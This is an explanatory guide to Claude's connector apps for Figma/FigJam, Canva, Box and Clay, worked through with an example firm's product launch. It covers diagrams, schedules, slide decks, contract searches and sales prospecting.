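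Anthropic's help page misleadingly describes the interactive Figma app as a way to "review and annotate designs". *Figma*, Anthropic's directory page for the connector, lists nine tools, and none of them appears to add annotations. One of them, `generate_diagram`, makes the diagrams.

FigJam could already make diagrams from a typed request. Maginative's *Figma Brings New Generative AI Features to FigJam* describes an earlier AI feature that produced timelines, organisation charts and meeting templates. With the Claude app, users could start from an existing conversation with Claude, or from a document they had given it, without explaining the plan again in FigJam.

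### From a document to a drawing

Users can start with a written request, a PDF, an image or a screenshot, according to CMSWire's *Figma Integrates Anthropic's Claude to Generate Diagrams Inside FigJam*. They ask for the diagram in Claude and go to FigJam only at the end, although the headline suggests that Claude works inside FigJam.

Claude reads the material and writes the diagram in Mermaid, a plain-text language for describing diagrams. The text lists the steps and the connections between them, and software positions the shapes. Claude then calls `generate_diagram`, and Figma turns the text into an editable drawing. The user sees the drawing in the chat and can open it in FigJam, where colleagues can comment on it and change it.

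The tool requires only a title and the Mermaid text. It does not receive the original PDF or photograph, so the diagram can only be as accurate as Claude's reading of that file. If the manager of the example firm photographs a whiteboard and Claude misses a faint arrow, Figma cannot restore it.

Figma has written a skill, a set of instructions that an assistant loads before doing a particular job, to help AI assistants avoid this kind of mistake. *generate-diagram* tells assistants to collect enough real information before drawing, ask the user one or two questions if the request is vague, and leave gaps rather than invent steps. Figma wrote it with programming assistants in mind, so Claude may not always follow it in an ordinary chat, but it describes the same tool.

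An assistant can also send Figma a sentence about what the user is trying to do, which Figma uses for telemetry (data about how people use the tool). Someone charting a confidential project might want to keep that sentence vague, although the chart itself will reveal much more.

Figma creates a new file in the user's drafts as soon as the call succeeds. Claude does not need to show a preview first, unlike in Slack's message composer. Creating a draft is less risky than posting a message, because a bad diagram is unlikely to mislead anyone until the user shares it.

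### A flowchart with one decision

Suppose the manager wants the team to know what happens after testing. Claude could write this:

```mermaid
flowchart LR
    test[Test the product page] --> ready{Ready to launch?}
    ready -->|"Yes"| launch[Launch on 2 March]
    ready -->|"No"| fix[Fix the faults]
    fix --> test
```

The first line defines a flowchart that runs from left to right. Each step has a short ID, such as `test`, followed by the text shown in the drawing. Square brackets make a box, and curly brackets make a diamond, the usual shape for a decision. Each `-->` draws an arrow, and the text between vertical bars is its label.

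Two arrows leave the diamond. "Yes" leads to the launch and "No" leads to repairs, and the last line leads from repairs back to testing the page. Claude needs to write each step's full text only once, with its ID, and can then refer to the step by the ID alone.

Small errors in this text can break the diagram. For example, Figma warns assistants not to use `end` as an ID, though it is an obvious name for the last step, because Mermaid reserves that word. The tool also rejects emojis.

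### The launch as a Gantt chart

A Gantt chart is the kind of chart that Asana calls a timeline. Here is the example firm's plan, with the same three sections as its Asana project:

```mermaid
gantt
    title March launch
    dateFormat YYYY-MM-DD
    excludes weekends
    section Content
        Research :research, 2026-02-02, 5d
        Writing :writing, after research, 5d
    section Website
        Product page :page, after writing, 5d
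        Testing :testing, after page, 3d
    section Launch
        Launch day :milestone, launch, 2026-03-02, 0d
```

Each task's name comes before the colon, and its ID, start and length come after it. Research, for example, starts on 2 February and takes five days. Writing has `after research` in place of a start date, so it starts when research ends. Launch day is a milestone, which marks a single point in time rather than a period of work.

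The line `excludes weekends` tells Mermaid to count only working days in a task's length. Mermaid's *Gantt diagrams* explains that if a task runs into an excluded day, Mermaid adds a day to the end of the task, and if the excluded days fall between two tasks, it leaves a gap and starts the second task afterwards. Research therefore fills the week of 2 February, and writing starts on Monday 9 February. Testing ends on Wednesday 25 February, which leaves the firm its two spare days.

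The manager can also exclude single dates. If the firm closed on Monday 16 February, a US public holiday, adding another `excludes` line would move the product page to 17–23 February and testing to 24–26 February, leaving one spare day instead of two.

Figma removes some of Mermaid's features before drawing a Gantt chart, so users may want to check that the finished chart skips weekends. Without the `excludes` line, writing would start on Saturday 7 February and testing would appear to end on 19 February, six days too early. Claude could avoid the problem by giving every task its own start date. But then a delay in writing would no longer move the product page or testing, and the chart would lose its main advantage over a typed list of dates.

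### When writing runs three days late

Now suppose that writing takes eight working days instead of five. Claude only has to change `5d` to `8d` on the writing line, and Mermaid works out the rest:

| Task | Original plan | Writing takes three more days |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2–6 February | 2–6 February |
| Writing | 9–13 February | 9–18 February |
| Product page | 16–20 February | 19–25 February |
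| Testing | 23–25 February | 26 February–2 March |
| Launch day | 2 March | 2 March |

The delay is one day longer than the two spare days, so testing ends on launch day. The launch does not move because Claude gave it a fixed date. The new chart would show the testing bar running past the launch marker but would not mark this as a problem. The manager has to notice it or ask Claude whether the plan still works.

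This recalculation happens in the Mermaid text, before Figma makes the drawing, and the chart already in FigJam most likely stays as it was. Figma says `generate_diagram` cannot move individual shapes or edit a diagram piece by piece after making it, and advises assistants that generating a new diagram is usually faster when the content changes. Figma does not describe any lasting link between the bars, so if the manager lengthened the writing bar by hand in FigJam, they would probably have to move the product page and testing bars by hand too.

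Like the timelines Claude draws itself, the FigJam chart isn't linked to the firm's plan in Asana. The manager could ask Claude to read the current dates from Asana and draw a new chart, but that chart could soon be out of date too.

Unless Claude tells the tool to use an existing file, each new chart creates another file, so four attempts leave four drafts to clean up. Old links are a bigger nuisance. If the manager had posted the first chart in Slack, colleagues who followed that link would still see testing end on 25 February, with two days to spare.

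Claude can put the new chart in the same file by giving the tool the file key, a code in the file's web address. The tool adds the new chart without removing the old one. Figma suggests asking users whether to replace the old chart or keep the two side by side. Keeping both may help a team see what has changed, but somebody should label them.

Colleagues may also have edited the first chart. If a designer had added two days of photography in FigJam and Claude then drew a new chart from its old Mermaid text, the new chart would leave out the photography. The manager should therefore ask Claude to read the board before redrawing anything that other people have worked on. Claude can do this with the `get_figjam` tool, which returns the board's structure and screenshots of its parts, according to *FigJam and Diagram Tools*, a developer guide from March 2026.

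A manager who only wants to know how a delay would affect a plan may not need FigJam. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Claude gets interactive visuals to enhance learning* (2026) reports that Claude's own visuals, introduced in March, can change as the conversation goes on. The manager could try delays of one, two and three days in the chat, then make a FigJam chart of the plan the team chooses.

### Which diagrams the tool can make

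At first the tool could make flowcharts, sequence diagrams, state diagrams and Gantt charts. Entity-relationship diagrams, which programmers use to plan databases, came in April 2026.

| Diagram | What it shows | Possible use in the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Steps and decisions | Deciding whether the product page is ready |
| Sequence diagram | Messages between people or systems, in order | How the payment form checks a card with the bank |
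| State diagram | The conditions something can be in, and what moves it from one to another | An order that goes from placed to paid to sent |
| Gantt chart | Tasks and their dates | The schedule from research to launch |
| Entity-relationship diagram | Kinds of records in a database and the links between them | Customers, their orders and the products they buy |

The tool cannot make mind maps, pie charts, Venn diagrams or several of Mermaid's more specialised types. Figma tells assistants to explain this to the user instead of calling the tool. If the manager wants a pie chart of the launch budget, Claude can draw one in the chat, but it will not be editable in FigJam.

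Figma's list of unsupported types includes "timeline" and "journey", which are the names of two Mermaid formats. A user can still ask for a project timeline, which Claude should make as a Gantt chart, or a map of a customer's journey, which it should make as a flowchart.

Figma strips colours and other styling from Gantt charts, so the manager cannot get red testing bars by asking Claude to put the colour in the Mermaid text. Mermaid's tags for finished, active and critical tasks normally change how the bars look, but those differences probably disappear too. Finished research would then look the same as testing that had not begun.

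Mermaid sequence diagrams can include notes attached to participants, but Figma removes these notes without reporting an error. Claude might therefore tell the user that it has added an explanation that does not appear in the drawing.

The tool cannot change the fonts in an existing diagram, but the user can do so in FigJam. Moving one box by hand is also probably quicker than describing the move to Claude. Figma tells assistants to stop after two unsatisfactory attempts at the same diagram, then ask what is wrong or suggest that the user edit it in FigJam. This is good advice, because a third version based on the same misunderstanding is unlikely to be much better.

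### From making diagrams to editing boards

Figma began to loosen these limits in March 2026. AlternativeTo's *Figma opens direct AI agent design on canvas* describes a new tool, `use_figma`, that let programming assistants such as Claude Code create and change designs in Figma files. This included some of the interface design that the January app had left out.

On 28 April, Figma extended this kind of access to FigJam with a new skill, `figma-use-figjam`, which let assistants read and change the contents of a board, according to thehuman2ai's *Figma* (2026). The March guide shows that programming assistants could already read FigJam boards and add diagrams to them, so the important new ability was changing existing content. thehuman2ai overstates the change by writing that FigJam had previously been out of reach for these assistants.

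An assistant with this access can rewrite the text on a sticky note, shape, arrow or table cell, as SkillsMP's copy of the skill shows. It can also upload images to the board. For the launch chart, it could shift the testing bar, colour it red and attach a note about the lost spare days without drawing a new chart.

Figma recommends combining the two tools. The assistant first makes a basic diagram from Mermaid, then uses `use_figma` to add the colours and notes that Mermaid could not carry over. For a schedule that depends heavily on styling, Figma suggests building the timeline directly on the board without Mermaid. This gives the assistant more control, but it has to work out the position of every bar, and a later delay in the schedule means moving the bars one at a time.

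Figma also released a skill for planning whole projects. According to skills.sh's *generate-project-plan*, it turns a product requirements document into a FigJam board. The assistant proposes sections for the board, and the user picks which to include. For each section, the assistant suggests the content and how to display it, and the user confirms. This involves more questions than a single request for a Gantt chart, but a mistake in the first section is less likely to spread through the plan.

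It is unclear how much of this people can use in an ordinary Claude conversation. Most of the material about `use_figma` concerns programming assistants, and Anthropic's directory page for the Figma connector lists `generate_diagram` and `get_figjam` but not `use_figma`. The tool may still be available, because the directory's lists for Asana and Slack are also incomplete. A user can find out by making a test diagram and asking Claude to change the colour of one shape.

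Teams should also be careful about relying on these skills for regular work. The licence included with an earlier copy of them on GitHub describes them as a beta feature that Figma may change, suspend or discontinue without notice.

### Anthropic's own whiteboard

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic released its own whiteboard as a beta on all paid plans (Anthropic, *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data*, 2026). Users can talk through a messy plan out loud, and Claude turns it into a board with a timeline, including dates and the people responsible. Colleagues can then work on the board together in real time.

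The example firm could use one for its meeting after the launch. Each person would add notes about what went well or badly, and Claude could group them by theme and draft a list of tasks for each person. To discuss one part of the board, someone could drag a box around it and ask Claude about it.

Claude Whiteboards deals with one of the main inconveniences of the FigJam process. Anthropic says that when people moved Claude's work to another program, Claude often had no live access to later changes. Keeping the board inside Claude avoids this problem, and Claude can use the same information in a spreadsheet or dashboard. Anthropic does not say whether tasks on a whiteboard timeline are linked, so the manager would still need to check the testing date after moving the writing date.

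FigJam makes more sense for a team that already keeps its boards and designs in Figma. Users can turn a finished Claude whiteboard into a document or slide deck, or continue working on it in Lucid, Miro or Vani by Zoho, but Anthropic does not name FigJam as an option. The manager could presumably ask Claude to redraw the plan with `generate_diagram`, but the new drawing would not keep the whiteboard's layout.

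By then, Anthropic was Figma's competitor as well as its partner because it also had Claude Design. That tool can produce a clickable interface within minutes, according to The Decoder's *Figma bets on human judgment at Config 2026* (2026).

Cornelißen reported that Figma, Shopify and the legal AI company Harvey were not ready for that month's upgrade to interactive connectors. So, as in January, Claude made a diagram and the user went to FigJam to work on it.

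## Canva: designing presentations

Canva is an online program for making presentations, posters and social media posts, for beginners and professional designers. In its January announcement, Anthropic said users could write presentation outlines in Claude, then customise the branding and design "in real-time to produce client-ready decks" (sets of slides).

Claude could already make Canva designs before January 2026. The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership* dates the first connection to July 2025. The main addition in January 2026 was the brand kit, a stored set of a company's logos, colours and fonts. According to TechDefused's *Canva adds on-brand design generation inside Claude*, presentations made in Claude could now follow the kit from the first draft.

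### Claude writes the slides and Canva designs them

Canva has written a skill that guides Claude through making a presentation. Claude expands the user's text or an existing Canva document into a plan for every slide. It then looks up the user's brand kits, asks which to use if there are several, and sends the plan to Canva's generator. The user picks one of the resulting designs, and Claude saves it as an editable deck and gives the user a link.

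Composio's *How to connect Canva MCP with ChatGPT Work* reproduces Canva's instructions to AI assistants for planning a deck. The plan should include the deck's main messages and a paragraph on how its story develops. Each slide also needs an exact title, three to six bullet points, a suggested chart or picture, and speaker notes.

Claude has to put all of this into one request because the generator has no access to the conversation. If the user said earlier that the deck should not mention prices, Claude must repeat that in the request. The skill goes straight from the plan to the generator, so users who want to review the outline first need to ask.

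Canva's generator, Magic Design, determines how the slides look. It can take up to 60 seconds, according to Canva's *Usage policy*, and a 15-slide deck can take three times as long as a five-slide one. It returns several candidate designs with thumbnails, and Canva's *generate-design* tells developers to let the user choose. Claude must then make a second tool call to turn the chosen design into an editable file in the user's account.

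The plan requirements below come from Canva's *MCP tools and rate limits*.

| Step | Who does it | Canva tool | Canva plan needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the outline | Claude | None | None |
| Choose a brand kit | The user, or Claude if there is only one | `list-brand-kits` | Pro or above |
| Design the slides | Canva's generator | `generate-design` | Any |
| Pick a candidate | The user | `create-design-from-candidate` | Any |
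| Edit text and images | Claude | `edit_design` | Any |
| Change the dimensions | Canva | `resize-design` | Pro or above, with a limited trial on Free |
| Export the deck | Canva | `export-design` | Any, but quality varies |

People with a free Canva account can make, edit and export a deck, but they cannot apply a brand kit. Generating designs may use up their monthly Canva AI allowance, which is separate from Claude's usage limits.

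A company that makes the same kind of deck every month can have Claude fill in a Canva brand template. One Canva help page lists this feature as available only to Enterprise customers, while another, apparently newer, lists it for every plan except Free and Pro Lite.

### The launch as a six-slide deck

Suppose the manager of the example firm has to present the March launch to an important client on Monday 9 February, the first working day after the research ends. The manager pastes the launch plan into Claude and asks for a six-slide outline. Giving the number helps because Canva tells assistants to use at most five slides unless the user asks for more.

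| Slide | Title | Content | What the manager should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Our new product arrives on 2 March | Product name, launch date and both companies' logos | The logos are correct and do not cover the title |
| 2 | What our research found | Three findings from the research of 2–6 February | Every figure, because the plan contains none |
| 3 | What the product does | Main features and a picture | The picture shows the real product |
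| 4 | Three weeks to launch | Writing 9–13 February, product page 16–20 February, testing 23–25 February | The dates, and the length of each bar in the chart |
| 5 | What could delay us | The two spare working days before the launch | Whether the client should see this slide at all |
| 6 | What happens next | The client's tasks and a review meeting on 12 March | The client has agreed to them |

The second slide is the riskiest because the plan the manager pasted doesn't include the findings from the firm's finished research. Under Canva's instructions, as Composio reproduces them, assistants should not leave placeholders such as "[TBD]". If they lack the data, they should propose realistic figures and label them "example values".

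This is worse than Figma's advice to leave gaps. A blank space on a slide is embarrassing, but the manager will notice it, whereas a claim that 64% of customers would buy the product looks finished. The label only helps if it is still there after the design step. The manager should either give Claude the findings or tell it to leave them blank.

### How close the designs were to finished

The generator does not always keep the user's words. In *I’d fire Claude if it was a designer*, the creative director of the agency Online Optimism describes testing Claude and Canva in about March 2026. The director asked for an Instagram graphic and supplied the exact text, a layout and the name of a brand kit. The first designs had different text and looked nothing like the description.

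The director then built a template by hand and had Claude fill it in. Claude placed a photo over part of the text box and could not move it to a lower layer. It also made the text too small for the box. On the launch deck's first slide, a newly inserted client logo could also cover the title. Replacing an existing image avoided the problem because the new image took the old one's layer.

The director spent about two hours with Claude getting one graphic, in two sizes, almost finished, but made a six-slide Instagram carousel by hand in 26 minutes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, since the two hours included learning how the connector worked and trying things that failed. But even the last test, with an improved template and prompt, timed out three times before the director split the request in two, and the text still needed moving.

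The trial tested social media graphics, so it does not show how well Canva designs a whole presentation. It is still useful evidence, because presentations use the same generator and editing tools. Canva's own evidence is weaker. In February, the company reported that people had made more than 12 million designs through its connections to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, but it did not say how many needed repair before use.

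The generator accepts a brand kit when it makes a new design, so it is too broad to say that Claude cannot use brand kits, as Online Optimism also concluded. The criticism is fairer for later edits, where Claude could not read exact colours from the kit, apply its fonts or find graphics stored only there. Canva's list of brand kits gives Claude names, ID codes and preview images, so the manager should supply the exact colour code when asking for a change.

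Canva suggests asking the assistant what it can and can't do, but Claude's answers were unreliable in the agency's trial. Claude said it could take everything it needed from the brand kit, then later said it couldn't. It also offered to create the design to the director's specification before explaining that it couldn't draw the necessary shapes.

### Editing and exporting the deck

Canva's *Feedback to Finished*, a skill for acting on reviewers' comments, is a better guide to the limits. It says Claude could rewrite text, change its size and colour, replace images, and move or resize items. Claude could not change the typeface, backgrounds, shapes, animations or slide order, so users had to make those changes in Canva's own editor.

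Claude can now add text boxes and slides, although the skill still lists these as things it cannot do. Canva has since combined nine of its design tools in Claude into two, `read_design` and `edit_design`, and `edit_design` can insert both. Canva does not mention lifting the skill's other limits, so users probably still have to open the editor to change a typeface.

Claude's edits stay in a draft until Claude saves them. If a launch moves from 2 March to 9 March, Claude can replace the date throughout the deck. But a careless replacement would also change a review meeting on "12 March" to "19 March", because "12 March" contains "2 March". Canva tells assistants to check with the user in cases like this.

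After an edit, Canva returns a preview of only the first changed slide. Claude has to request the others one at a time, so the manager should ask to see every changed slide before agreeing to save. If a colleague edits the deck in a browser at the same time, Claude's draft can become invalid, and Claude then has to start again (Canva).

Canva's instructions conflict on when Claude should ask for approval. The saving tool requires Claude to show the user the finished changes before saving them. The feedback skill instead has Claude get approval for a list of planned changes, then make and save them without asking again. A manager using the skill could agree to "make the title punchier" and see the new title only after Claude had saved it.

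Resizing creates a new design and leaves the original unchanged. This is handy for turning the deck into a widescreen version, but the firm then has two decks to correct if the launch date changes.

Claude can export a deck as a PDF, a PowerPoint file, images or a video, if Canva supports that format for the design. Free accounts export at standard quality. On any plan, the export may fail if the deck contains premium elements the user hasn't licensed, so the manager should try it well before the meeting.

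The manager should also send the client the file itself, because Canva's download links soon expire. In the agency's trial, the exported files had long strings of numbers for names, and Claude could not rename them. A name like "Launch plan" would look more professional.

### Opening Canva beside the chat

The words "in real-time" were barely accurate for the January app, in which the user described a change and Claude showed a preview of the result. In its February announcement, which covered both ChatGPT and Claude, Canva promised a live design preview only in ChatGPT.

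The November 2026 upgrade came much closer, since users can watch Claude's changes appear in the open design, as Cornelißen reports. Anthropic says they can also make changes themselves.

The design probably opens in Canva's full editor, though Cornelißen explicitly describes a full editor only for Notion and Confluence. If Canva has one too, the manager can choose a different typeface by hand and then ask Claude to shorten any title that no longer fits. Claude still couldn't change the typeface unless Canva has given it a tool for that.

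### Choosing between Canva and Claude Design

Since April 2026, users have also had Claude Design, Anthropic's own design tool. Claude builds the first version from a description, without Canva's generator. Users can then edit the text directly, comment on any element, drag and resize items, and adjust spacing and colour with sliders. Anthropic's *Claude Design* says they can export the result as a PDF, PowerPoint or HTML file, and can now use the tool from any conversation with Claude.

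To keep work on brand, Claude Design lets users import a design system, a company's set of reusable components and styles. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors* that Claude Design checks its work against the chosen system before showing it. A software company may already have a design system, but a small firm is more likely to have a logo and a few colours in Canva.

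When Claude Design launched, Canva announced that users could turn their Claude Design drafts into fully editable Canva designs, MarTech Series reported. Canva also began importing HTML, so users can bring an interactive page made by Claude into Canva and change its colours or layout without asking Claude to rewrite the code.

Canva is the better choice if the firm already keeps its brand kit and old presentations there, or if colleagues who do not use Claude will need to edit the deck. It may also be the only choice on Claude's Free plan, because in June Claude Design was a beta for paid plans, and Enterprise administrators had to switch it on.

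Claude Design is the better choice when the exact wording matters, because the text does not have to pass through a second generator that may rewrite it. The manager would still need to check the research figures, since Claude can invent a number in either product.

The manager could also make the deck in Claude Design and send it to Canva for colleagues to finish. It would be best to settle the wording first, because later changes in Claude Design may not reach the copy in Canva.

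## Box: finding, previewing and questioning files

Box is an online file store that companies use for contracts, presentations, images and other documents. A company can control who can view and who can edit each file or folder. Access to a folder usually extends to the files inside it. Box runs Claude's requests with the permissions of the person who connected the account, so Claude can find only what that person can open.

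In January, Anthropic said that users could search for Box files, preview them in the conversation, extract insights and ask questions. According to Box's *First Look*, the connector already had tools for searching files and asking questions about them, and the January release added the visual preview. Users could now see the original document next to Claude's description of it.

### From a request to an open page

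In a company, a Box administrator first has to make Claude available and a Claude administrator has to configure the connection. Each user then signs in to Box from Claude.

When the user asks for a file in ordinary words, Claude searches Box and can narrow the search by folder, file type or date. Box returns each match's name, description, type, size and web link. Claude can then preview the right file in the chat, or ask the user to choose if several look alike.

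An open preview sends Claude the file's name and the current page number, but not the page itself. Composio's *Box MCP*, which reproduces Box's instructions to AI assistants, says Claude has to request an image of the page to see its contents. If the user asks "what does this graph mean?", Claude should use the page number to fetch the right image without asking which page they are on.

Claude sees a page only if it requests it, so Box slightly overstated the feature when it later wrote that the assistant "sees" exactly what the user sees. A user who wants an answer about a chart can tell Claude to look at the current page.

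### Three ways to get an answer from a file

Claude can search for files, read a file's text, or pass a question to Box AI, Box's own question-answering service. Claude receives different material in each case, though the chat may look much the same.

| Operation | What Claude receives | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A list of matching files and their details | Finding a document whose name or location the user has forgotten |
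| Read | The text of the file | Careful questions about one document, especially with follow-ups |
| Ask Box AI | An answer, with quoted passages when available | One question about several files |

The January app let Claude filter a keyword search by metadata, the labelled facts that a company attaches to a file, such as the supplier's name or a contract's end date. On 12 February, Box added a separate tool that searches by metadata alone (Box, 2026). This is more precise than a keyword search, but only if somebody has filled in the labels.

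When Claude reads a file, Box sends it a text version, preferably one that keeps the document's headings and structure. Claude can then compare clauses and answer further questions without going back to Box. However, a long file takes up much of Claude's context window, and 20 long files may not fit.

With Box AI, the file stays in Box's system. Box passes the question and the file's content to a language model, then sends Claude the answer with citations, each of which includes a passage from the file. Asking Box AI about a confidential clause can therefore bring the clause's text into the Claude conversation.

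Box AI also adds a second place where a mistake can happen. If it misreads a contract, Claude has only its answer and perhaps a few quoted passages from which to catch the error. Box tells assistants to read a single file directly where possible, because this is faster and more efficient. A user who prefers Box AI can ask for it by name.

Box AI can also extract the same fields from many documents. The user might ask for each contract's supplier, end date and notice period, and Claude would get a value for each. Box offers a more expensive "enhanced" version, which Claude should use only if the user requests it. Extraction does not change the contracts or save the results in Box.

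### Finding a supplier's notice period

Suppose the example firm is changing its packaging for the launch and wants its contract with the old supplier, Harlow Packaging, to end on launch day, 2 March. On Monday 2 February, the manager asks Claude to find the contract and say how much notice the firm must give.

Claude searches for "Harlow contract", finds a PDF called "Harlow Packaging agreement", reads it and answers that the firm must give 15 days' notice. The manager counts back from 2 March, concludes that the notice can wait until Sunday 15 February and plans to send it on Friday the 13th.

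The manager then asks Claude to open the contract and scrolls to the "Termination" clause, which requires 15 *business* days' notice. The deadline is therefore Monday 9 February, and a notice sent on the 13th would have kept the contract running until 6 March.

With the preview, the manager no longer has to rely on Claude's wording. Claude answered from a text version of the contract, while the preview shows the pages as the two companies signed them. The manager can also read the nearby clauses, which might set a different period for the first year or require notice by post.

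If Claude had used Box AI, the quoted passage might have shown the missing word sooner. But an accurate quotation can still leave out an exception in the next sentence, so it is worth opening the page for anything that costs money.

Box warns that Box AI sometimes gives inaccurate answers about calculations, tables and numbers, and that it ignores page numbers. The manager should therefore ask for the clause's number or heading instead of its page, and count the days on a calendar.

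### When the search misses a file

Now suppose the two companies signed an amendment last year that raised the notice period to 20 business days. The real deadline is 2 February, the day the manager asked. If the firm gives notice on 9 February, the contract will end on 9 March, a week after the launch.

The preview cannot reveal this mistake because it shows the original contract, which does specify 15 business days. Checking the preview would make the manager more confident in the wrong date.

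Claude could miss the amendment for several reasons. The file might be called "Variation 1" and not contain the word "contract". It might be a scan with no searchable text, or sit in a folder that the manager isn't allowed to open. Claude might also stop searching once it finds a document that seems to answer the question.

The manager can ask Claude to list everything in the folder that holds the contract, then search again for the supplier's name with words such as "amendment" and "variation". Box returns long folder listings in batches, so Claude needs to fetch every batch. Neither step will find files the manager has no permission to see, so the manager has to ask whoever looks after the firm's contracts about those.

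New files can also be missing from answers about a Box Hub, a collection of files on one subject, because Box has to index them first. Box says this may take up to an hour, though most files take minutes. An amendment uploaded just before a meeting might not be included in the answer.

### Limits on file size, scans and numbers of files

Claude can read files of up to 50 MB, but Box tells it not to open a preview if the content to display would exceed 3 MB. For a PDF, the whole file counts toward that limit. Claude can therefore answer questions about a 10 MB PDF contract, but the user has to follow the link and open the contract in Box to check the answers. Scanned contracts are often large, so they are among the most likely to exceed the preview limit.

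The preview supports more than 50 file extensions, including those for PDFs, Office documents, Google Docs, photographs, Photoshop images and technical drawings. The list doesn't include video, audio or plain `.txt` files.

Claude can read a file only if Box has produced a text version of it. Otherwise, Claude gets an error. Box AI, however, often gives no error when a request exceeds its limits. Box says the tool usually cuts the material down and processes what it can.

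For a single document, Box AI processes the first 2 MB of text. Box's *Available tools* still lists the old 1 MB limit, but Box has since announced the increase. Two megabytes is more than 300,000 words of English, so hardly any contract will reach the limit.

The file limit matters more. Box AI accepts up to 25 files per question from outside software, compared with 10 in Box's own interface. If the manager asked which of 40 suppliers required more than a month's notice, the answer might leave out 15 of them without any warning. It would be safer to split the contracts into two groups of 20 and ask for a result for every file.

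Box's tool list allows extraction from several files at once, but its guide to Box AI limits each request to one file. The server may make a separate request for each file, but the manager should count the results either way.

Scanned pages are harder still. Box's current guide says automatic text recognition works only with structured extraction, in which the user specifies the fields to fill in. An older Box post says free-form extraction could also handle scanned PDFs, but warns that handwriting might not work. The guide also lists a limit of five images or pages per request. If this limit applies to scanned PDFs, Box AI would miss a notice clause on page nine.

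The manager may be able to get around this by going to the clause in a preview of the scanned contract and asking Claude to read it, since Claude can request an image of any page in an open preview. The scan would have to fit within the preview's 3 MB limit.

Claude can use Box AI only if an administrator of the company's Box account has enabled the AI API, and not every Box subscription includes every category of tools. In Box's own interface, Box AI for documents requires a Business plan or above, and questions about several files require Enterprise Plus or above. The same requirements may apply through Claude. Without Box AI, Claude can still search, read and preview a firm's files, because those tools are on by default.

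### Uploading, moving and editing files

By January 2026, according to Box's release notes, its server could also upload files, create folders, add comments, and change files' names and descriptions. It could upload a new version of an existing file, but only to a folder that the company had not shared with outsiders.

Claude apparently gained the ability to move Box files after the January launch. In spring 2026, Box introduced controls that let administrators choose which tools AI assistants could use, and gave moving files as an example of an action companies wanted to allow safely. Claude can now move files and folders if an administrator turns on the tools.

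Editing was the weakest part of the January app. Claude could read a Word document but could not reliably update the original. In June, Box (2026) let Claude download PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, change them and save them back. Claude could then correct a date in the launch presentation itself instead of giving the manager new text to paste in.

This feature is off by default. To turn it on, a Box administrator has to enable the upload and download tools, and an owner of the company's Claude account has to add Box's web addresses to those Claude may contact. The feature also works only where Claude can run code, because Claude has to transfer the file itself.

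Claude can also upload a new file, copy an existing one, create a folder or post a comment without an administrator turning anything on, but renaming a file, moving it or replacing its contents is off by default. This is mostly sensible, since an extra copy is easier to deal with than a contract that is missing from its usual folder. Box lists no tool for deleting files, so the manager would have to remove unwanted copies in Box.

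According to a later Box update, administrators can now also choose a different set of tools for each AI platform. For example, a company could let Claude edit presentations but limit another assistant to reading them.

### What the November upgrade added

Box was one of the examples in the November 2026 upgrade, but Cornelißen does not describe what its view includes, so it is unclear whether users get all of Box beside the chat or only a larger version of the preview.

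Full access to Box's folders would be the more useful change, because the manager could open the Harlow folder next to the conversation and notice a file called "Variation 1" that they hadn't thought to search for.

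## Clay: researching companies and contacting prospects

To find new customers, sales teams choose companies that are likely to buy, work out who makes the decision there, and write to or phone that person, called a prospect. This process, called prospecting, takes a long time because the information is spread across different sources. In Clay's (2026) launch-day description, a salesperson might identify someone on LinkedIn, get an email address from another service, then check the company's website for news and job boards for signs of growth.

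Clay collects this information from more than 200 suppliers, though Claude can use only some of them unless the customer sets up access to others. A customer often starts with an incomplete record, such as a name and an employer, and pays Clay to fill in missing facts, such as the company's size, its funding or the person's email address. Salespeople call this enrichment.

Claude could already research companies on the public web. The Clay app added contact details and business data that are hard to find there. Anthropic said in January that users could also draft "personalized outreach" (messages written for each prospect) in the conversation.

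### From a type of customer to a list of names

Suppose the example firm's new product is a coffee subscription for offices. The manager wants to sell it to software companies in Boston with 50 to 200 employees and asks Claude to find some.

Clay can now search for companies by location, headcount and industry, but it probably couldn't in January. The prompts Clay suggested on launch day were each about a particular company, and according to its documentation, the people search needs a company's web domain or LinkedIn page. At launch, users therefore seem to have had to choose which companies to prospect themselves.

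The manager then needs to find the person who buys the coffee at each company. If the manager doesn't know who that is, Clay suggests asking "who manages X at company". Claude can narrow the search by job title, location and time in the current role. The manager might ask for people who started in the last six months, since a new office manager may be more willing to change suppliers. Titles vary between companies, so a search for "office manager" could miss a "workplace coordinator" who does the same job.

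The results appear in the chat as a table, 20 at a time, up to 100 in total. The manager can filter the table, remove people who don't fit, and ask Clay to add email addresses, phone numbers or work histories for the rest. In Claude Code, the results appear as text.

Clicking "Open in Clay" saves the results as a table in the user's Clay account. Looking up one person's email doesn't create a table by default, so a manager who wants to keep the list should open it in Clay before leaving the conversation.

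### Drafting and sending the message

The manager can now ask for an email to each person that mentions something specific, such as the company's new office. One of Clay's sample prompts is for a message of under 130 words about a company's recent product launches and an executive's public comments. Anthropic's directory page for the connector, *Clay*, lists seven tools for finding contacts and companies and adding data about them, but none for writing emails, so Claude presumably writes the text itself from the data Clay returns.

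The directory lists no tool for sending emails either. Composio's *Clay MCP server for AI agents and assistants* has a longer list of 17 tools, so the directory page is probably out of date, but Clay's own instructions also send the message by another route:

| Route | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Gmail or another email service | A connection between that service and Claude |
| Sequencer, Clay's program for sending a series of emails | A Function that adds the person to a series |
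| Another company's sequencer, such as Outreach | A Function that includes that program |
| Copying the draft by hand | An email account |

A Function is a workflow that a company builds in Clay and makes available to its staff. Clay's *MCP troubleshooting and FAQs* explains that without one, Claude won't use the company's sequencer. The firm in the example is small and probably has no Functions, so the manager would use Gmail or copy the drafts.

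Sending each email separately is slower, but it lets the manager read each one first. With a sequencer, adding one person may start a series of follow-ups as well as the first message, so the manager should know what all the messages say before asking Claude to add anyone.

### Asking suppliers in turn

Clay looks for email addresses with a "waterfall", which queries data suppliers one at a time in a fixed order. It uses several because no supplier has everyone's address, and the ones that cover nearly everyone make more mistakes than those that check their records carefully but cover fewer people.

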